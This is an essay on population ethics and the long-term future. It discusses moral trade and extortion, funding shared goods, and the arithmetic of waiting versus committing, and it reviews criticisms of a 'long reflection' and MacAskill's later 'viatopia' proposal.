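Two groups gain much less from trade if both their views are linear. If each controls half the stars, each can get half of its ideal alone, so even a perfect bargain can only double that. Using all the stars for a shared design helps both groups only if each rates that design more than half as good as its own favourite. MacAskill guesses that such designs usually won't exist, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than the next best. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are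 happiest could therefore have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

In some cases, groups with different views have nothing to trade. Suppose one group holds the total view, another holds a critical level of 2, and every star can support part of A or part of B. Whenever a star moves from A to B, the first group loses and the second gains, so no exchange of stars helps both. Dividing the stars equally doesn't help either, because on the critical-level view a universe that is half A and half B is much worse than an empty one. It stays worse than empty until A's share falls below about 9%.

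Even where compromise could bring gains, whether people achieve them depends partly on who holds power. If one person controls everything, no one can bargain on behalf of everyone else's views. A majority could ban what a minority values most, even if the majority barely cares about it. And the people who would live in the resulting future cannot take part, because they don't exist yet.

### Threats

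When people can bargain over what they value, they can also threaten what others value. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob can give in and lose resources he would have used well, or refuse and risk the animals suffering if she carries out the threat. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose out to people who make them.

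Different views in population ethics leave people open to different threats. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering is an easy target, because an extortionist would only have to threaten to create a few tormented beings. Someone who holds a critical-level view could face a stranger threat, the creation of trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living.

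If people carry out even a small but meaningful share of threats, Forethought expects a mostly-great future only on the easygoing kind of bounded view, which subtracts bads from goods before applying the bound, and only if that view gives bads little extra weight. If a legal system could reliably prevent such threats, the future would fall short of mostly great only on linear views. MacAskill called extortion his "biggest worry" about spreading power widely and relying on trade. Nobody has designed a system that rewards honest trades but not threats, and someone paid to stop doing harm may have started only to collect the payment.

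### Paying for what everyone values a little

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor propose a type of trade that could work even when everyone's preferences are linear. For example, suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each person most wants to fill it with simulations of themselves, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Everyone also values some shared good, perhaps a civilisation of flourishing people, but only a thousandth as much. Acting alone, each person fills a galaxy with copies of themselves and gets a value of 1. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it at a thousandth of the value, for a total of 1,000.

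Each person would do slightly better still by keeping their own galaxy for copies while everyone else contributed. Better contracts may not solve this. In one model in the proposal, 100 million people can each sign a contract that costs them $1 and brings them $900 worth of the shared good if 90% sign. The contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. People might even edit their minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody could persuade them to contribute to it. The proposal therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax. According to the proposal, though, coordination would change nothing if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods whatever the price, as many seem to do today.

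This would help with population ethics only if the good that people share is the right one. Humans might agree to fund vast numbers of happy humans when other minds could flourish more on the same energy, or to leave most of space as a nature reserve. MacAskill and his co-authors also consider cooperation without contact, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar minds in distant parts of the universe will choose. That removes the temptation to leave others to contribute, but they worry that the civilisations able to cooperate this way may share only the values that helped them reach that point, such as survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful for almost any purpose. A universe full of expanding, well-informed minds that felt nothing and wanted nothing would have no wellbeing in it, so neither the total view nor the average view would count it as a success.

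### What hedging cannot cover

Neither method gives any weight to a view that nobody has thought of, which in 2022 would have included the Saturation View.

Trade also depends on what people want when they make the deal. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would let people who don't trust each other make deals but would also bind them to deals they later regret. Suppose the common-sense group gives up every galaxy except the Milky Way, and the new owners fill the others with people living at a level of 1, as in future A. If an argument later persuades the first group that a new life improves the world only above a level of 2, they will see almost the whole universe as a disaster and have only one galaxy left to trade.

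## Is it better to wait, and could a long reflection work?

A civilisation that can't solve the problem by hedging could delay the decision. Waiting has option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open, because the civilisation may learn more before it has to choose.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better. Suppose a civilisation has a 0.6 probability of picking the right view of population ethics if it commits now, and 0.9 if it reflects first. The right view is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Waiting adds a probability r of disaster, either a catastrophe or a group that seizes control and imposes a wrong answer. Delay also reduces the value of whatever the civilisation goes on to achieve by a fraction d. Committing now is then worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.9(1 − r)(1 − d), so waiting is better if (1 − r)(1 − d) exceeds 2/3. If delay loses nothing,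 waiting is better as long as r is below a third. Dangers that the civilisation would face either way don't count towards r, because they reduce the value of both options by the same proportion.

A third is a lot of risk to accept, and modest changes to the numbers lower that limit. If reflection raised the chance of success only to 0.7, waiting would be the worse choice once r passed about 14%. If acting on a wrong view still achieved half the possible value, the limit would be about 16%. Someone who thinks a wrong choice could be as bad as the right one is good should accept up to a 75% risk of extinction to reflect, but only a one-in-three risk of capture, since capture leads to the outcome they most want to avoid.

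### What delay costs

Waiting would forgo an enormous number of lives, but only a tiny share of the possible total. If each of the 10²² reachable stars could support 10 billion people who live for a century, every second of delay would forgo about 3 × 10²² lives. Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that we lose about one part in five billion of the total each year as galaxies recede beyond reach. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would lose 0.0002% of the total, and a million years would lose 0.02%. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would make up for a delay of about 50 million years. So even on the total view, which counts all those lost lives, d is close to zero and the decision depends on r.

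On a person-affecting view, d can be enormous. People alive today will die within about a century unless medicine stops them ageing, so postponing technology that might save them could deprive them of most of their potential lifespan. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts this view to ask when to develop AI far more capable than humans. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many settings, the best plan is to develop such AI quickly and pause only briefly before full deployment. In a reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be one component of a more plausible view.

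Waiting therefore favors some of the views it would keep open over others. The conflict shrinks if people develop the medicine first and postpone only the settlement of space, since hardly anyone alive today needs other galaxies to be settled.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill call their version of waiting the long reflection. In Ord's account, humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risks to its survival and potential are low and stay low, and then takes its time considering what kind of future to build. Formulalessness' *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord's aim, "a final answer to the question of which is the best kind of future". This could be the true answer, if moral questions have one, or the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection. If some disputes can't be resolved, Ord would look for the best conciliation between the remaining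 views.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of the idea from interviews. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with extinction risk near zero, technology far beyond ours and no attempt to settle other star systems. For a civilisation that may last billions of years, he thinks this is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it.

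The suggested lengths vary enormously, as the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry shows by listing them together. Ord proposes "centuries (or more)", a research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in one interview, perhaps a million. Combining these with the numbers above gives the highest risk that waiting could add per century and still be worthwhile:

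| Length of reflection | Value lost to delay | Highest added risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.00001% | about 1 in 13 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | about 1 in 250 |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.02% | about 1 in 25,000 |

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six and says humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at that level. If waiting kept the risk that high and committing would have ended it, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 220 years. A million-year reflection might also need protection from natural hazards. Ord thinks these pose a risk of at most about one in 10,000 per century, but a risk of that size would give a 63% chance of disaster over a million years. The longer proposals therefore require existential security first, and much of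 the criticism concerns what it would take to achieve it.

### A world held still

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection would require a world government. Irreversible change often comes from many people making similar small choices, which within a few decades add up to something too hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would mean restraining nearly everyone, whereas preventing a nuclear war means restraining a few exceptional actors. He also argues that people would get used to a static world of moral debate and might come to think it ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

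Family size is a good example of such drift. Forethought estimates that the US would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. No one chose the smaller population, but a total utilitarian might count it as a huge loss. To prevent every change of this sort, a government would have to control how many children people have.

A long reflection wouldn't need to regulate family size, though. Small populations can grow again, so a few centuries of small families would close off very little of what might happen in space. The rules have to prevent far fewer acts, such as launching settlers to other stars, having machines enforce a constitution permanently, or designing descendants who cannot disagree. Hanson's objection still applies, because a single launch might be enough to claim a galaxy, so somebody must be able to prevent every launch.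 His fear that the debate would never end also still applies. On the total view, a humanity that reflected on Earth forever would lose almost as much as one that died out, so permanent reflection belongs in r alongside catastrophe.

Critics also doubt that humanity can get existential risk close to zero before it reflects. Doing so will probably require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and space, which the reflection was supposed to inform. Settling a second planet, for instance, would protect people from a disaster on the first, but it would also start dividing up space. I don't see a full reply to this objection. Defenders can only recommend the safety measures that close off the fewest options.

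Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises the same difficulty and adds that moral philosophy may need real situations to work on. In his 2022 book, MacAskill partly answers this by calling for a variety of cultures with fairly free migration between them, so that people can show which societies suit them by moving. Their moves would be useful evidence about wellbeing but much weaker evidence about population ethics, because only people who exist can migrate.

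### Who would be choosing

An option is valuable only if whoever holds it would use it well. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* applies this to a common argument for preventing extinction, that survivors can decide later not to settle space. Suppose that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and that a surviving humanity has an even chance of being careful or careless. A careful civilisation reflects and stays at home, which has a value of 0, while a careless one settles the galaxies without reflecting, which has a value of −1. Survival then has an average value of −0.5, because the careless civilisation doesn’t use the option to stay at home.

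This objection is strong against equating survival with open options, but much weaker against efforts to prevent capture and hasty settlement, which aim to make the careful case more likely. Lukas Gloor, one of the critics quoted there, grants that some option value remains, since our descendants will know more about the world and may see the risks differently. But one commenter on the post notes that the argument works best when the options are one's own. Humanity might reflect for a thousand years and endorse enormous suffering for the sake of greater happiness, which would hardly reassure someone with a suffering-focused view.

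In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) doubt that concern for the distant future will become a leading ideal worldwide, or lock in as a value, while humans remain as they are. Humans favour themselves, those close to them and the near future, and an abstract ideal about unborn generations rarely motivates them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humans need moral enhancement, by biological means if necessary. The same partiality would make it hard to persuade people to delay settling the stars for the sake of distant generations.

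Some delays don't need that much altruism, since political leaders may want to slow changes that threaten their own position. Such self-interest might support a pause of years or decades, but it gives nobody a reason to keep debating for 10,000 years. The problem with moral enhancement is that a programme to make everyone more impartial could settle population ethics by changing the people who were going to discuss it. Caring more about people who already exist than about possible people is a bias on the total view, but a person-affecting theorist may regard it as roughly correct.

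Schliesser (2023) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that nobody has authorised MacAskill or his movement to legislate for humanity. MacAskill wants open-minded and "morally exploratory" values to guide the future, but many people hold close-minded or cautious views that they don't wish to explore, and Schliesser expects indignation and resistance. Defenders of a long reflection can answer that a rush to the stars would also impose one group's values without anyone's consent, and would be harder to undo. That is a reason to prefer waiting, but it doesn't give the people who organise the waiting any authority over those who object.

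### Would reflection reach an answer?

The 0.9 probability in the example rests on the assumption that long reflection leads towards the right view. Forethought's essay on convergence gives several reasons to doubt this. People today agree on a good deal, but they have hardly begun to reflect, and their views could diverge as they continue. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in any direction are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is also weak evidence that reflection will lead to the right population ethics, because slaves, workers and women advocated for themselves, whereas people who don't exist cannot complain that nobody created them.

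Moral realists hold that some moral views are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, well-informed people might come to agree, but most of them could find the correct view alien. Some realists think that believing an act is right necessarily motivates a person to do it. In that case, people may avoid learning what is right, as they might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity. Other realists think a person can believe an act is right without being motivated to do it, so a whole society could accept the total view without changing how it acts.

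If there are no such facts, the gap between what morality demands and what people want is narrower, but there is less reason to expect agreement. The essay describes many "free parameters" in ethics, questions that consistency and better information don't settle. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to let arguments move them from their starting views. Powerful AI advisers wouldn't necessarily help, since people might pick advisers who share their starting views, as politicians do now.

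Population ethics seems especially exposed to this problem. The impossibility theorems mean we have to choose which principle to give up, and no further fact about the world dictates that choice. Reflection could still expose mistakes and lead to new theories, as it did with the Saturation View. MacAskill has said he would hope for convergence if a correct view exists, and that a failure to converge after so much informed thought would make him more doubtful that there is any fact of the matter. Under anti-realism, the 0.9 has to mean something more modest, perhaps the chance that each person ends up with a view they would stand by. If those views differed, people would have to fall back on trade or Ord's conciliation.

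Reflection could also go wrong without anyone seizing power. Forethought mentions ideas so catchy that people who consider them tend to become believers and lose interest in alternatives. A debate lasting thousands of years would give such ideas plenty of time to spread.

A society could try to protect its debate with permanent guarantees of tolerance and free speech, but those would themselves be locked in. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, since some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu add that a tolerant society may let in intolerant movements, which could then win and impose a worse lock-in. Locking in protection for dissent is still less bad than locking in the total view, because people can go on arguing for any view of population ethics, including views the drafters hated. But someone has to decide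 when dissent has become a threat, and whoever holds that power could abuse it.

### From one long pause to many short ones

MacAskill now puts less weight on a single long pause. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces his term for a halfway stage, a society well placed to reach something close to the best future even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. The long reflection is then one proposal for what viatopia might look like. He compares the idea to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go.

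MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal end-state and aims for it, and with "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias tend to look dystopian to later generations. Protopianism gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, and may favour quick gains over the long term. A viatopian society would instead have things that are useful whatever it ends up wanting, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and structure debate so that better arguments tend to win.

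This avoids the demand that the world stand still, but it is also vaguer. Nobody can directly check whether a society is on track for the best future without knowing something about that future. The views also disagree about which losses are irreversible in a way that matters. On a person-affecting view, each death during the wait means something important is permanently lost, while on the total view a new person can make up for it.

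The practical measures are easier to assess. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists several, though MacAskill warns that he hasn't vetted them deeply and that some may do harm.

Delaying space settlement would keep the most options open, since almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond it or owns anything there. Other limits could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. On the total view, the delay would lose very little value. The main obstacle is that governments don't take the subject seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. Restraint inside the solar system would be harder to sustain. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches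 the Earth, so a country that broke the agreement could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

Slowing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would postpone many decisions at once, but also the medical benefits that weigh heavily in Bostrom's person-affecting calculation. Rival countries would be tempted to cheat on a slowdown, though MacAskill thinks that spying would expose cheats quickly and that most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months. Alternatively, a single country or coalition could build a lead large enough to let it pause. That would give people more time to think but leave fewer of them in control of what happens next.

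For that reason MacAskill also wants to prevent autocracy, so that many people share in the choice of values. He suggests buying military AI from several suppliers and requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Some of his other suggestions conflict with the attempt to slow down. For example, speeding up AI development in democracies could keep autocracies from dominating but might also contribute to an arms race.

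Explicitly temporary commitments are the most direct answer to the lock-in paradox. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. They opened talks on definitive agreements after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the US to join. MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a set amount of computation, which makes sense if machines might do centuries of thinking in a year. However, nobody can rely on temporary rules for long, and every renewal gives powerful groups another chance to rewrite them.

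Expiry dates work less well for decisions about how many people to create. Suppose a 20-year law lets each of ten billion people make nine digital copies of themselves, and they all do. When the law comes up for renewal, nine in ten voters will exist because of it. Letting it expire could stop further copying, but it couldn't return the world to ten billion people without killing the rest.
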